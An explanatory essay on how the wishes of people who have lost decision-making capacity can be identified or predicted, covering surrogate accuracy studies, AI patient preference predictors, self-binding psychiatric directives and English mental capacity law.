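People with cognitive impairments still have preferences, and carers can sometimes identify them without using words. Behaviour analysts developed a method for people with severe intellectual disabilities and have since used it with people with dementia. A carer holds out two items, such as a magazine and a piece of fruit, and notes which one the person reaches for. She repeats this with every possible pair (15 pairs for six items), swapping sides in case the person always takes whatever is on the left. She then ranks the items by how often the person picked them. To check the ranking, she can see whether the person will do a little more of some simple activity to get the top item.

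This resembles Yu's experiment but uses real objects instead of pictures on a screen. It also works for people who never had capacity, who can still show a carer or an assistant what they like.

The method could show whether Ruth reliably prefers sausages to an omelette or takes whichever plate is closer. Repeating it a week later would show whether the preference lasts. The results could inform a judgement about her present enjoyment, but could not show whether she has revised her vegetarianism. The method doesn't work for the decision about the care home, because a carer can't hold out two homes, and photographs would test which picture she likes.

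Many people with mild to moderate dementia can say what they like and give fairly steady answers about everyday matters, such as when they like to get up, what music they enjoy and whether they want company at meals. Steady answers are good evidence of a person's preferences on those matters, but answers may vary because a question was badly worded or the person was having a bad afternoon.

Clinicians can also use a scale called ACED to assess whether a person understands, appreciates and can reason about everyday decisions. The 2024 systematic review *Cognitive, Emotional, and Daily Functioning Domains Involved in Decision-Making* describes the scale, which researchers have found useful even with patients who neglected themselves or could no longer manage everyday tasks alone. The review also covers a questionnaire for carers about a person's practical judgement on safety, medicine, money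 and social life.

An assistant could combine some of this evidence. If Ruth tells it on three separate mornings that she likes eating with other people, reaches for the seat at the shared table, and eats more when she sits there, all three suggest that she prefers company at meals. They would be a better basis for arranging her lunches than ten years of orders placed from a kitchen where she ate alone. They might even indicate what she would enjoy at the care home, although someone else would have to weigh that against her refusal to go.

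### Patients who show nothing

All these methods need the person to do something, and some patients can't. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 2006 study in which Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman. She had been in a vegetative state for five months after a head injury, awake at times but with no sign of awareness. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each request produced distinct brain activity, similar to that of healthy volunteers, which showed that she was following the instructions even though she could not respond outwardly.

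Doctors call this cognitive motor dissociation. Bodien and colleagues (2024) looked for it in a larger group in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, using brain scanning and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. According to the summary in *Pandora's Box*, the study covered 353 adults at six international centres. Their median age was about 38, and half had a traumatic (physical) brain injury. Among patients who showed no visible response to commands, 25 per cent responded on at least one of the two tests. Those who responded were more likely to be young, to have a traumatic injury, and to have been injured longer ago.

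In the same study, only 38 per cent of patients who visibly responded to commands also responded on the scan or the EEG. One reason may be that the task is hard. Bodien and colleagues point out that a patient has to understand the request and keep up the mental effort for some time, which probably takes more attention and memory than obeying one command at the bedside. Only 35 per cent of participants had data from both tests, so some patients had just one chance to show a response. A patient who does not respond on a test may be unaware, but may also be asleep, exhausted or deaf.

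A patient who looks as unresponsive as someone in a coma may be awake, in pain, and strongly opposed to what is about to happen. *Can she hear me?* (2026) reports that up to one in four patients whom doctors diagnose as awake but unaware show covert responses. A value learner gets no choices from any of these patients, but it should not record that as indifference, because they may have preferences they can't express.

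A patient who imagines tennis when asked shows that she can understand and follow an instruction. This doesn't show that she understands her injury, can decide about a ventilator, or prefers a particular outcome. It does give doctors a reason to look harder for a way she can answer questions, perhaps by imagining tennis for yes and her home for no. An AI assistant with a long record of her choices could make that search seem unnecessary, because it would have an estimate of what she wants before anyone had tried to ask her.

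## Tests of predicting what an incapacitated person would choose

If Ruth had a stroke tomorrow and couldn't speak, her doctor would probably ask one of her daughters what Ruth would want. Researchers have measured how often relatives get this right, and an AI system has to be at least as accurate.

### How often relatives are right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe the usual method. A researcher asks a competent patient to imagine, for example, that a stroke has left her in a coma for months, that she is unlikely to wake, and that she can't breathe without a machine. The patient says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped. Her surrogate then predicts her answer without seeing it. Across 16 studies, with 151 imaginary situations and 2,595 pairs of patients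 and surrogates, the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time.

Surrogates whom the patients had chosen predicted no more accurately than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. Talking about treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either, and several studies found that physicians predicted less accurately than surrogates.

A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports agreement ranging from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. Some of the studies it covers give more reason to think that conversation helps. In a 1997 study, 60 pairs of patients and surrogates considered life-sustaining treatment during permanent confusion. Surrogates predicted better if they had listened to the patient discuss her values with a member of the research team, but their accuracy still averaged only 63 per cent.

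These percentages can make surrogates look better than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered imaginary strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates' predictions matched the patients' choices 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and 195 of the surrogates predicted that they would. If those 195 predictions had been assigned to patients at random, about 95.1 per cent of all the predictions would still have been right. A statistic called kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa is (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1), or about 0.18. The surrogates correctly predicted only one of the five refusals. In another situation, which offered a place in a clinical trial, kappa was slightly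 below zero.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further and describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh in general but fair for some questions. Ruth's daughter can tell without help that her mother would want a broken wrist set, but she needs help with questions on which people disagree or Ruth is unusual.

A surrogate may not be able to judge from her own confidence when she needs help. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35 per cent of patient-surrogate pairs agreed on goals for the end of life, and agreement had little to do with how confident the surrogates were. It also cites research in which 78 per cent of surrogates said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Some surrogates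 in real hospitals who don't choose what the patient would have chosen may therefore be deciding what is best for the patient, not trying to predict the patient's choice.

David Wendler, a co-author of the review of 16 studies, says in *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?* that surrogates have the most trouble when the imaginary situation radically changes the patient's mental state. He adds that people are unsure what they themselves would want if they had Alzheimer's. Surrogates therefore seem to predict worst in cases like Ruth's, and some of their errors may be about wishes the patient had never settled.

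### An answer that nobody can check

All these studies tested people who could still answer for themselves. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* why nobody can run the most important test, which would check predictions for patients who have lost capacity. Such a patient can't confirm a prediction about what she would choose with capacity. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her later. If she recovers, the illness or the treatment may have changed her outlook, and with it her answer.

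Suppose a predictor estimates that Ruth would refuse a ventilator, but Ruth, who can still speak, says she wants one. Her answer doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, because predictors of this kind estimate what a patient wanted when she last had capacity. Her answer may be a clue to what she used to want, and it may deserve weight of its own, as Earp and his co-authors accept.

Researchers cannot directly test a prediction of what an incapacitated person would choose, but they can use two substitutes. They can compare predictions with competent people's answers about imaginary situations, as they do when testing surrogates. They can also follow people who are close to losing capacity, predict their choices using only older data, and compare the predictions with what these people say shortly before the loss and again if they recover. The second method suits delirium better than dementia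 because it works best when people recover.

### How long a treatment wish lasts

A prediction can match what a patient said last year and still be wrong about what she would say today. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies in which a total of 5,711 patients were asked about their wishes at least twice. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

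Some of this instability may be noise. Murali and her co-authors counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, and the studies asked between two and seven times. A patient with a fixed view might still give the opposite answer to a yes-or-no question 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because she is tired. If researchers ask her twice, there is an 18 per cent chance that her answers differ. If they ask her seven times, the chance rises to 52 per cent, so more than half of such patients would be counted as unstable even though none had changed her mind.

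Noise can't explain all the changes, because some followed events in the patients' lives. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. An assistant should treat these changes differently, because a hospital stay may have taught the first group something about hospitals, while the second group may have kept the same values and been wrong about the facts.

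Reviewers disagree about how often patients' preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma and colleagues, which found that most patients keep their preferences and about 30 per cent change them unpredictably. Murali and her co-authors attribute earlier findings that preferences were more stable to studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

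Broad aims may last longer than choices of treatment. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people (median age 84) for 24 weeks after an acute illness. Between 68 and 89 per cent consistently rated each of five aims as important: quality of life, independence, comfort, supporting those close to them, and staying out of hospital. Only 32 to 43 per cent rated extending life as important. But it is easier to keep saying that comfort matters than to keep giving the same answer about a ventilator, and Murali and her co-authors found no difference in stability between goals and specific preferences. Aims that nearly everyone shares also settle few decisions. Ruth could rate both independence and staying out of hospital as important, but the care home would reduce her independence and might help keep her out of hospital.

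Changes in people's preferences limit how accurate any predictor can be, human or machine. Suppose 30 per cent of people would now answer a yes-or-no question differently than they once did on a form. A predictor that reproduced every form answer would then be right about 70 per cent of present answers. One that reproduced 70 per cent of the form answers would be right about 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), if its errors were unrelated to who had changed their answer.

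### Predicting from a population

Shalowitz and his co-authors asked whether a doctor could predict a patient's choice without knowing anything about her as an individual. They built a rule from opinion surveys, including one in which 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she would refuse it otherwise.

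The researchers tested the rule on situations from the surrogate studies. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates in 78.4 per cent of the same ones. Both figures are well above 68 per cent, probably because these situations were easier than average. Many of the descriptions gave no odds of recovery, so the researchers had the rule predict acceptance if the wording was hopeful and refusal if it was gloomy.

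Surprisingly, this crude rule was as accurate as people who had known the patient for years, but the two make different kinds of mistake. The rule gives the same answer for every patient in a hopeless coma, so it is wrong about all those who would want to stay alive. A daughter who knows that her father's faith forbids giving up has some chance of predicting his choice correctly. A predictor could therefore raise average accuracy while making things worse for people with unusual views, and if it leads doctors to withhold treatment from someone who wanted it, nobody can correct the error afterwards.

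In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a full proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes how it would work. Researchers would survey a large sample of people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. A doctor would then enter an incapacitated patient's characteristics and medical situation, and the model would estimate the probability that she would want the treatment.

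For Ruth, it might show that 80 per cent (an invented figure) of retired women with her background would refuse a ventilator if they had advanced dementia. Rid and Wendler considered three ways a doctor might use such a figure: as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that the doctor follows unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default that the doctor follows unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values. Under a strong default, Ruth's daughter would need evidence to override a statistic about other women, but she might have only a feeling that her mother was different.

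### A model of one person

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model that learns from the individual patient. It begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Even if a population model predicted that most young women like S would refuse tube feeding, a model of S might detect signs in her messages that she would want it.

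They would start with an ordinary large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text so that its output becomes more like that text. They list five kinds of material, which the table applies to Ruth.

| Material | What exists for Ruth | What it could show about a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Her writing and records of past choices | Emails, diary, medical notes, ten years of food orders | Little, unless she wrote about illness |
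| Her answers to questions about imaginary treatments | Nothing, because nobody asked | A good deal, if somebody had |
| Her choices in a game that makes her trade one benefit against another | Nothing | How she weighed length of life against comfort, at least in a game |
| Her daughters' answers about what she would want | Their memories, which may conflict | What they know, along with their mistakes |
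| Any of these, added to a model trained on population data | Whatever her family can collect | Mostly what other people want, where her own record is thin |

Engineers could give some material more influence by training the model on it more often, so that Ruth's medical notes counted for more than her shopping records. The team would honour requests to leave material out, such as old social media posts that no longer reflected her views. Ideally, they would have the patient's permission to build the model, and otherwise her surrogate's.

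The finished model would estimate which treatment Ruth would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how strongly she held each preference. These estimates could reveal a conflict. For example, she might have mildly preferred to refuse a ventilator but cared a great deal that her daughters, not a computer, made the decision. The model is intended for surrogates and clinicians deciding together.

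### What the tests have found

In April 2026, Earp and his co-authors said they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The evidence so far comes from tests of related systems.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) is the test closest to medicine. It used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of older people to train three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information probably found in a hospital record, and the third added richer details about the person's preferences. The researchers trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every fifth. All three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and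 the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time.

This test is an advance on argument alone, but its result is modest. It covers one question, and its 70.6 per cent accuracy is close to the 68 per cent that surrogates averaged across many questions. The figure also needs to be compared with a constant guess, because if 65 per cent of participants wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65 per cent of the time. Earp and his co-authors call the system a preliminary prototype similar to their personalised predictor, but it seems closer to Rid and Wendler's, since it learned patterns across survey respondents and not from one person's writings.

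Other researchers have built "digital twins", models meant to answer as a particular person would. Park and colleagues interviewed people, put each transcript into a language model's prompt, and had the model predict that person's answers to survey questions. Earp and his co-authors give the accuracy as about 85 per cent, and Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, gives 84. But the figure Park and colleagues report is relative. The models matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the models would be right about 68 per cent of the time. The survey questions were also about general attitudes, which may be easier to infer from an interview than a decision about a ventilator.

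Language models did much worse when given a person's past choices than when given interviews. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) showed them 20 of a person's choices between imaginary patients who needed a kidney, then asked them to predict that person's further choices. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement in their predictions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples predicted 82.4 per cent of choices correctly when people had to pick a patient, and 76.1 per cent when they could also be undecided. The examples therefore contained useful information that the language models failed to use.

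This matters for Ruth because her assistant has a record of her choices over ten years but no interview with her. Perhaps language models learn more from what people say about themselves than from their choices. The kidney test put the examples in the prompt and did no fine-tuning, so it doesn't rule out better results from the method that Earp and his co-authors propose. It also tested choices about strangers' treatment rather than people's own.

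None of these tests used people who had lost capacity. A project at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle may come closer. Belanger (2025), in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, describes how the researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad plans to predict patients' wishes from their injuries, medical history, earlier treatment choices and demographics. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later says what she would have wanted. He hopes to predict correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as surrogates do.

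Emily Moin, an intensive care physician whom Belanger interviewed, doubts that this check works. Some patients say their preferences changed after lifesaving treatment because they now know what it is like. The check also leaves out everyone who dies or never recovers the ability to answer. Moin expects hospitals to want such a system most for patients who have no relatives and can't communicate, but nobody will ever learn whether its predictions for those patients were right.

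Experts told Belanger in October 2025 that no hospital had yet deployed such a system. Ahmad had enrolled no patients and thought the technology could take more than a decade to reach them, if it ever did.

### Other people's data

Some philosophers would object to a population predictor even if it were always right. On the strictest version of their view, which Earp and his co-authors attribute to the philosopher Stephen John, a decision for a formerly competent person should rest only on reasons and evidence that she would have taken into account. Ruth's education may predict that she would refuse a ventilator, but it is very unlikely that she would have considered her education a reason to refuse one.

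The personalised predictor is one reply, since it would draw on Ruth's own words. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, offer another that works even if the strict view is correct. They point out that doctors in intensive care often have to decide by best interests, and argue that predictors could make those decisions more accurate, consistent and quick. Data about other people is easier to justify there, because if most people in a certain condition would rather not have a treatment, that is some evidence that the treatment isn't good for someone in that condition. But defending the predictor this way means no longer claiming that it reconstructs Ruth's own decision.

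The data may still reflect something other than patients' preferences about dying. Ahmad's *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on such orders might predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation. If he would have wanted it for religious reasons, the prediction may serve him well. But if similar patients avoided the orders because they feared that doctors would give up on them too soon, the prediction reflects their distrust of hospitals rather than a preference about dying.

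If race were left out, the model would predict that the patient wants what the majority wants, so it still wouldn't be neutral. Ahmad argues that treating two patients alike can be unfair if one reasons from autonomy and the other from duty to family or God. He would include evidence of such values, such as recorded spiritual preferences, which a hospital would need to collect before the patient lost capacity.

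### A prediction without her reasons

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who have both worked on the Swiss predictor, argue that a personalised language model couldn't grasp the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences, which they think is necessary to respect her former autonomy. Earp and his co-authors reply that people don't always form preferences by reasoning, and that whether a model "understands" depends on what the word means. They accept that the model probably lacks understanding if that requires a conscious feeling of how things fit together.

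This reply is fair about understanding, but a doctor would still have trouble checking a model's reasons. Ruth's doctor can ask her daughter why she thinks Ruth would refuse, and judge whether the explanation sounds like Ruth. If he asks a language model, it will also produce a reason in Ruth's style, but that reason may have played no part in the prediction, and Ruth may never have held it.

The wording of the question can also change the model's answer. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that politeness and word choice regularly affect a model's output, even though they have nothing to do with the patient. Earp and his co-authors suggest combining the answers to several wordings and training the people who write the questions, and they note that humans are sensitive to wording too. Suppose a model of Ruth answers "refuse" to six wordings and "accept" to four. A doctor could report the split,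 but it would measure how much the model's answer depends on wording, not how undecided Ruth was.

Some doctors think it is wrong to ask patients for a yes or no in advance, because the answer leaves out the circumstances it might depend on. Robert Truog, a bioethicist, told Belanger that whether he would want resuscitation might depend on his prognosis, the cost and what his children thought. *Patient preference predictors revisited* similarly objects that predictors ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, though it treats this as a design problem that engineers could solve. For a severe brain injury, a useful predictor might have to estimate whether the patient would accept a week of treatment while the outlook became clearer, as well as whether she would accept treatment at all.

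### Searching the record instead

Marchegiani poses a dilemma for defenders of the personalised predictor. If Ruth's record contains evidence of what she thought about the treatment, her family and doctors would do better to read that evidence directly. If it doesn't, the model will still produce an answer, filling the gap with patterns from the general text it was first trained on. It then does what a population predictor does, but less openly and in words that sound like Ruth's.

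Fine-tuning also loses the context of what someone said. Suppose Ruth was making medical decisions for a relative and wrote to her daughter, "No intensive care. He would hate it." Training on that message could make a model of Ruth more likely to refuse intensive care for Ruth herself, and nobody reading the model's answer could trace it back to a decision about someone else. A joke or a remark from a bad night fifteen years ago could have the same effect.

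Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's record by meaning, so that a search for "ventilator" could find a message about "being kept going by machines". It would show the original passages, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Ruth's daughter would see that the message about the relative did not concern Ruth, and set it aside.

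Weak evidence about a patient's wishes can still be relevant. A patient may never have mentioned ventilators but have written many small remarks about hospitals, pain, her mother's last years and not wanting to be a nuisance. No single remark settles what she would choose, but a statistical model might combine them better than her tired daughter would. If the daughter interprets them instead, the result depends on her accuracy, and surrogates are wrong about a third of the time even when they know the patient well. Researchers could test whether a model helps by giving some surrogates passages retrieved from the patient's writing, others a model's prediction, and others nothing, then comparing their guesses with what competent patients say they would choose.

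Marchegiani also argues that a fine-tuned model would almost certainly be less accurate than Park's, which had each transcript directly in front of it. That is plausible but untested. For Ruth, the retriever still has an advantage that doesn't depend on accuracy. When her record says nothing about ventilators, it can return nothing, and her daughter will know that she is guessing. (The designer would have to let it come back empty, since a search that always returns its ten nearest matches would bring back something about vacuum cleaners.)

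### Asking while she can answer

Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when a patient has left no guidance, but they would put at least as much effort into making such cases rarer. Their review suggests that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when an important treatment decision is needed. Digital tools could help more people discuss and record their wishes before they lose capacity.

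They give two reasons for preferring a recorded wish to an accurate prediction. A wish that Ruth stated is stronger evidence than one that a model inferred. It is also more than evidence. They quote Buchanan and Brock, who hold that an advance directive is an act by which a person decides something, as signing a contract is and a prediction is not. (Whether the decision should still bind once her wishes change is a separate dispute.)

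Funer and Hempeler acknowledge that advance planning has a disappointing record. Many people never complete a directive, and those who do often write something too vague for the decision that arises. The changes that Murali and her co-authors found count against directives as well as predictors, because a form can go out of date while the patient still has capacity to correct it. They recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded in advance. That helps a patient with heart failure who can still talk to her doctor, but it helps Ruth less, because she may not be able to decide when the time comes, and her daughter will need some guide to Ruth's wishes.

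A predictor could help at this earlier stage. Earp and his co-authors report a suggestion by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that the model should draft a directive while the person still has capacity, for that person to correct and approve. Nine years ago, Ruth's assistant might have written that she would refuse a ventilator if she could no longer recognise her daughters. She could have crossed that out or changed it to a month's trial, and the directive would then have recorded her decision instead of an estimate.

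Ruth's corrections would also have tested the model. If she changed 4 of its 10 draft answers, her family would know not to trust it much on questions she never reached. But she might approve the draft because it was already filled in, so the assistant should probably ask for her own answer before showing its guess. Moin also worries that people who talk to an AI system about these matters may talk less to their families. Ruth's daughters would need to hear her reasons as well as receive the form.

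### Predicting for a child

Young children pose a different problem because they have never been competent, so a model has no earlier competent wishes to reconstruct. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, consider a predictor that would estimate what a child will want later. They begin with Hannah, a 12-year-old who refuses a heart transplant and will probably die within months without it. They based her on a real patient, Hannah Jones, who later changed her mind, had the transplant, and at 18 said she was glad.

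Wilkinson and his co-authors conclude that such predictions can't support substituted judgment the way predictions for adults might, although they could inform a judgment about the child's best interests. A predicted future preference may also depend on the decision it is meant to guide. A girl who has the transplant may grow up to be glad of it, but if she goes home to palliative care instead, she may die before she is old enough to be asked. A model of the healthy Ruth avoids this problem because it describes a person who existed before the decision arose.

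## Surveys, laws and court cases on whose wishes prevail

Since philosophers disagree about whether Ruth's earlier or present wishes should prevail, a designer might turn to public opinion or the law. Public opinion leans towards present wishes, though less strongly when people imagine their own dementia. The law varies by country and by decision. The UK Supreme Court changed part of it in June 2026.

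### Deciding for others and for oneself

Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives* (2024), presented a version of Margo's case to 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51. Participants read that people with dementia sometimes develop a physical illness that is fatal without treatment. Some then chose whether they themselves should be treated in that situation, some chose for their best friend, and the rest learned what a stranger called Robin wanted.

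Participants then watched a 30-second time-lapse video of nature, meant to suggest the passing of years, and read that the same person was now in their seventies, had Alzheimer's disease, and wanted the opposite. The person had lost many memories and generally didn't recognise relatives. Participants then said whether the person should have the treatment. The table shows the share who followed the later wish.

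| Person in the story | Refused treatment before, wants it now | Wanted treatment before, refuses it now |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| The participant | 59% | 54% |

Most participants went against Dworkin's advice in all six cases, although they deferred less to their own later selves than to other people's. *'What would they want?'* (Young, 2024), a summary on the British Psychological Society's website, overstates this difference by giving the impression that people want their own earlier wishes to prevail.

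Participants also judged whether the person with dementia was still their "true self". When the person had once refused treatment but now wanted it, 75 per cent said the stranger was still their true self, and 51 per cent said the same of themselves. In most versions of the story, participants who thought the true self had survived were more likely to follow the later wish.

In the stories, people who now wanted treatment were always happy and people who refused it were always depressed, so participants may have responded partly to the mood. The participants were also fairly young and were deciding about life-saving treatment, so their answers are at best a rough guide to everyday choices such as whether to eat a sausage.

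Still, if a designer let the public set the default for Ruth's assistant, the result would depend on whether people were asked about someone like Ruth or about themselves. Roughly three in four might side with the present wish to be treated in her case, but only three in five in their own. Toomey and his co-authors warn that surrogates may therefore underestimate how often a patient would have wanted her earlier wish to prevail. Ruth's daughter, for example, may assume that her mother should get what she asks for now, without considering whether her mother would have agreed.

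### When older people would want to lose the power to decide

In *How to End Our Stories*, James Toomey (2021) asked older people when they would want the law to stop them from deciding for themselves. He surveyed 235 Americans over 62 and interviewed 25 residents of retirement communities in Massachusetts. The survey listed mental abilities and personal traits, such as short-term memory, moral values and the ability to recognise family. Participants picked the ones without which they would not want a change to their will to be legally binding.

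Toomey used the answers to compare three theories. "Cognitivism" makes capacity depend on how well someone's mind is working when she decides, which is roughly what American law tests. "Essentialism" makes it depend on whether the decision fits the values and traits that define her, and "narrativism" on whether it fits the story of her life. He reports a near-consensus for narrativism. Participants picked different items from the list, but almost all explained that they wanted to lose the power to decide only when dementia had broken the continuity of their lives.

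An essentialist assistant would treat every sausage Ruth eats as evidence against her capacity, while a narrativist one would have to consider whether a lifelong vegetarian could start eating meat as part of the same life, as many do.

The consensus depends partly on Toomey's interpretation. He classed long-term memory as a narrativist answer, though he admits that some people may have picked it as a sign of general decline. He also excluded 49 people who objected to government interference, reasoning that they had overlooked that the question covered relatives acting with legal authority. Some of them may have wanted nobody to interfere. The question was about wills, so the results may not apply to other decisions.

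He also found that, when asked how a surrogate should decide, 63 per cent of respondents wanted the decision they would have made themselves, but 33 per cent wanted an independent judgement of their best interests. Even a flawless preference predictor would not give the second group the judgement they wanted.

People seem open to predictors as an aid. In 2016 David Wendler and colleagues reported that most of the more than 1,000 American hospital patients they surveyed supported using one. In a 2022 study, *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors: Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They Are Used*, people who had served as surrogates liked the idea but wanted to decide how the predictors were used. Both groups were judging a tool that nobody had yet used on a real patient.

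### Asking to be overruled

Ruth will not recover and tell her daughter whether she made the right decision, but people with bipolar disorder can often judge such decisions in the healthier periods between episodes of mania and depression. Some of them want to write a self-binding directive, which instructs clinicians to override their refusal of treatment during a future severe episode. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release.

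*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. The survey included a question on whether people should be able to have their advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of 932 respondents diagnosed with bipolar disorder, 719 (77 per cent) thought this a good idea.

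In the survey, 565 people also gave usable reasons for their answers. Of the supporters among them, 89 per cent said that illness distorted their thinking. Of the 65 opponents, 40 per cent thought their views when unwell were still valid, and about half raised practical problems.

The true level of support may be lower. The charity emailed about 20,000 people, and fewer than 6 per cent, including carers, completed a questionnaire. Respondents also read, at the start of the question, that some people think such statements are a good idea.

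Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses looks back*, give what they believe is the first case report of someone using one. "Jessica", a woman in her fifties, knew that when manic she tended to stop taking a drug because it made her gain weight. In 2021 she wrote a plan with a facilitator and her psychiatrist. It listed signs that she had lost capacity, such as spending a lot and inviting strangers into her life, and asked for hospital treatment if she became very manic. She told the researchers that clinicians should follow the plan whatever she said later, because "that's me being my best friend".

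When she became manic, she rejected the plan and said she had written it while depressed. This was partly true, because the team had noticed her low mood at the first meeting, but they had postponed the work until she recovered. The finished document included her note that her thinking had cleared and a psychiatrist's assessment that she had capacity. Doctors detained her under the Mental Health Act. Almost a year later, after recovering, she said the plan should have prevailed, and she kept the self-binding part for next time.

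Jessica's case can't show how often this goes well, because she is one patient who was keen to tell her story, but it does show what an assistant would need to store. Dated evidence of her state of mind when she wrote the plan answered her objection, which an entry reading "Jessica wants to go to hospital when manic" would not have done. She dealt with at least 13 professionals on her way to hospital, and only two of them used the plan, both from a team with colleagues on the project. An AI system would have helped her, without predicting anything, by showing the plan to the others.

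Far more people receive involuntary treatment without having asked for it. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that 63 per cent of 1,353 such patients in ten European countries approved of their admission when interviewed three months later. Those who had been forcibly medicated were less likely to approve. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which the share of patients who later thought their admission justified, or their treatment beneficial, ranged from 33 to 81 per cent. An AI system that overruled people on the assumption that they would later approve would often be wrong.

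Thanks given afterwards are also weak evidence by themselves, for the same reason that a person's final judgement is a poor way to score an AI system. Jessica's case is stronger because she approved both before and after.

Stephenson and colleagues explain that under English law her directive works as a request, which clinicians should consider when they decide whether to detain her but need not obey.

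Frank, the accountant whose Parkinson's drug made him gamble, could give his assistant a similar instruction if he had to take the drug again, such as to cap his spending at the arcade and ignore any request from him to lift the cap. Ruth could have written an instruction about meat. But Frank and Jessica know from experience what they will be like when they change, whereas Ruth would have been guessing about a state she had never been in and would not come back from.

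### The best-interests checklist

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs most decisions for people like Ruth. Everyone must presume that an adult has capacity until someone shows that she lacks it for the decision in question. She lacks capacity if an impairment of her mind or brain makes her unable to understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate her decision. Others must give her all practicable help to decide before they treat her as incapable, and they may not treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise.

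If she lacks capacity, others must act in her best interests and consider less restrictive ways of achieving the same purpose. The Act provides a checklist for best interests rather than a definition. The decision-maker must consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, involve her as far as practicable, and consult her carers and anyone she has named. He must also consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her decision.

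The checklist doesn't assign weights to its items. Ruth's vegetarian years and her appetite for sausages both count, and her daughter has to decide how much weight to give each. An engineer could program an assistant to go through every item, but would have to invent the weights needed to reach a decision.

The law gives more force to an earlier refusal of medical treatment. An adult with capacity can make an advance decision to refuse a particular treatment, and doctors must follow it if it is valid and applies to the situation. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, the adult must put the decision in writing and sign it before a witness. John's mother could have refused a ventilator this way. Her instruction about meat isn't covered because it doesn't concern medical treatment. John has to take it into account, but the Act would let him conclude that her present enjoyment mattered more.

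Present wishes can also prevail when a life is at stake. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a 73-year-old man with schizophrenia refused to have his infected foot amputated. He lacked capacity, and his doctors expected him to die without the operation. The judge visited him, gave great weight to how he saw his own life, and ruled that forcing the operation on him was not in his best interests.

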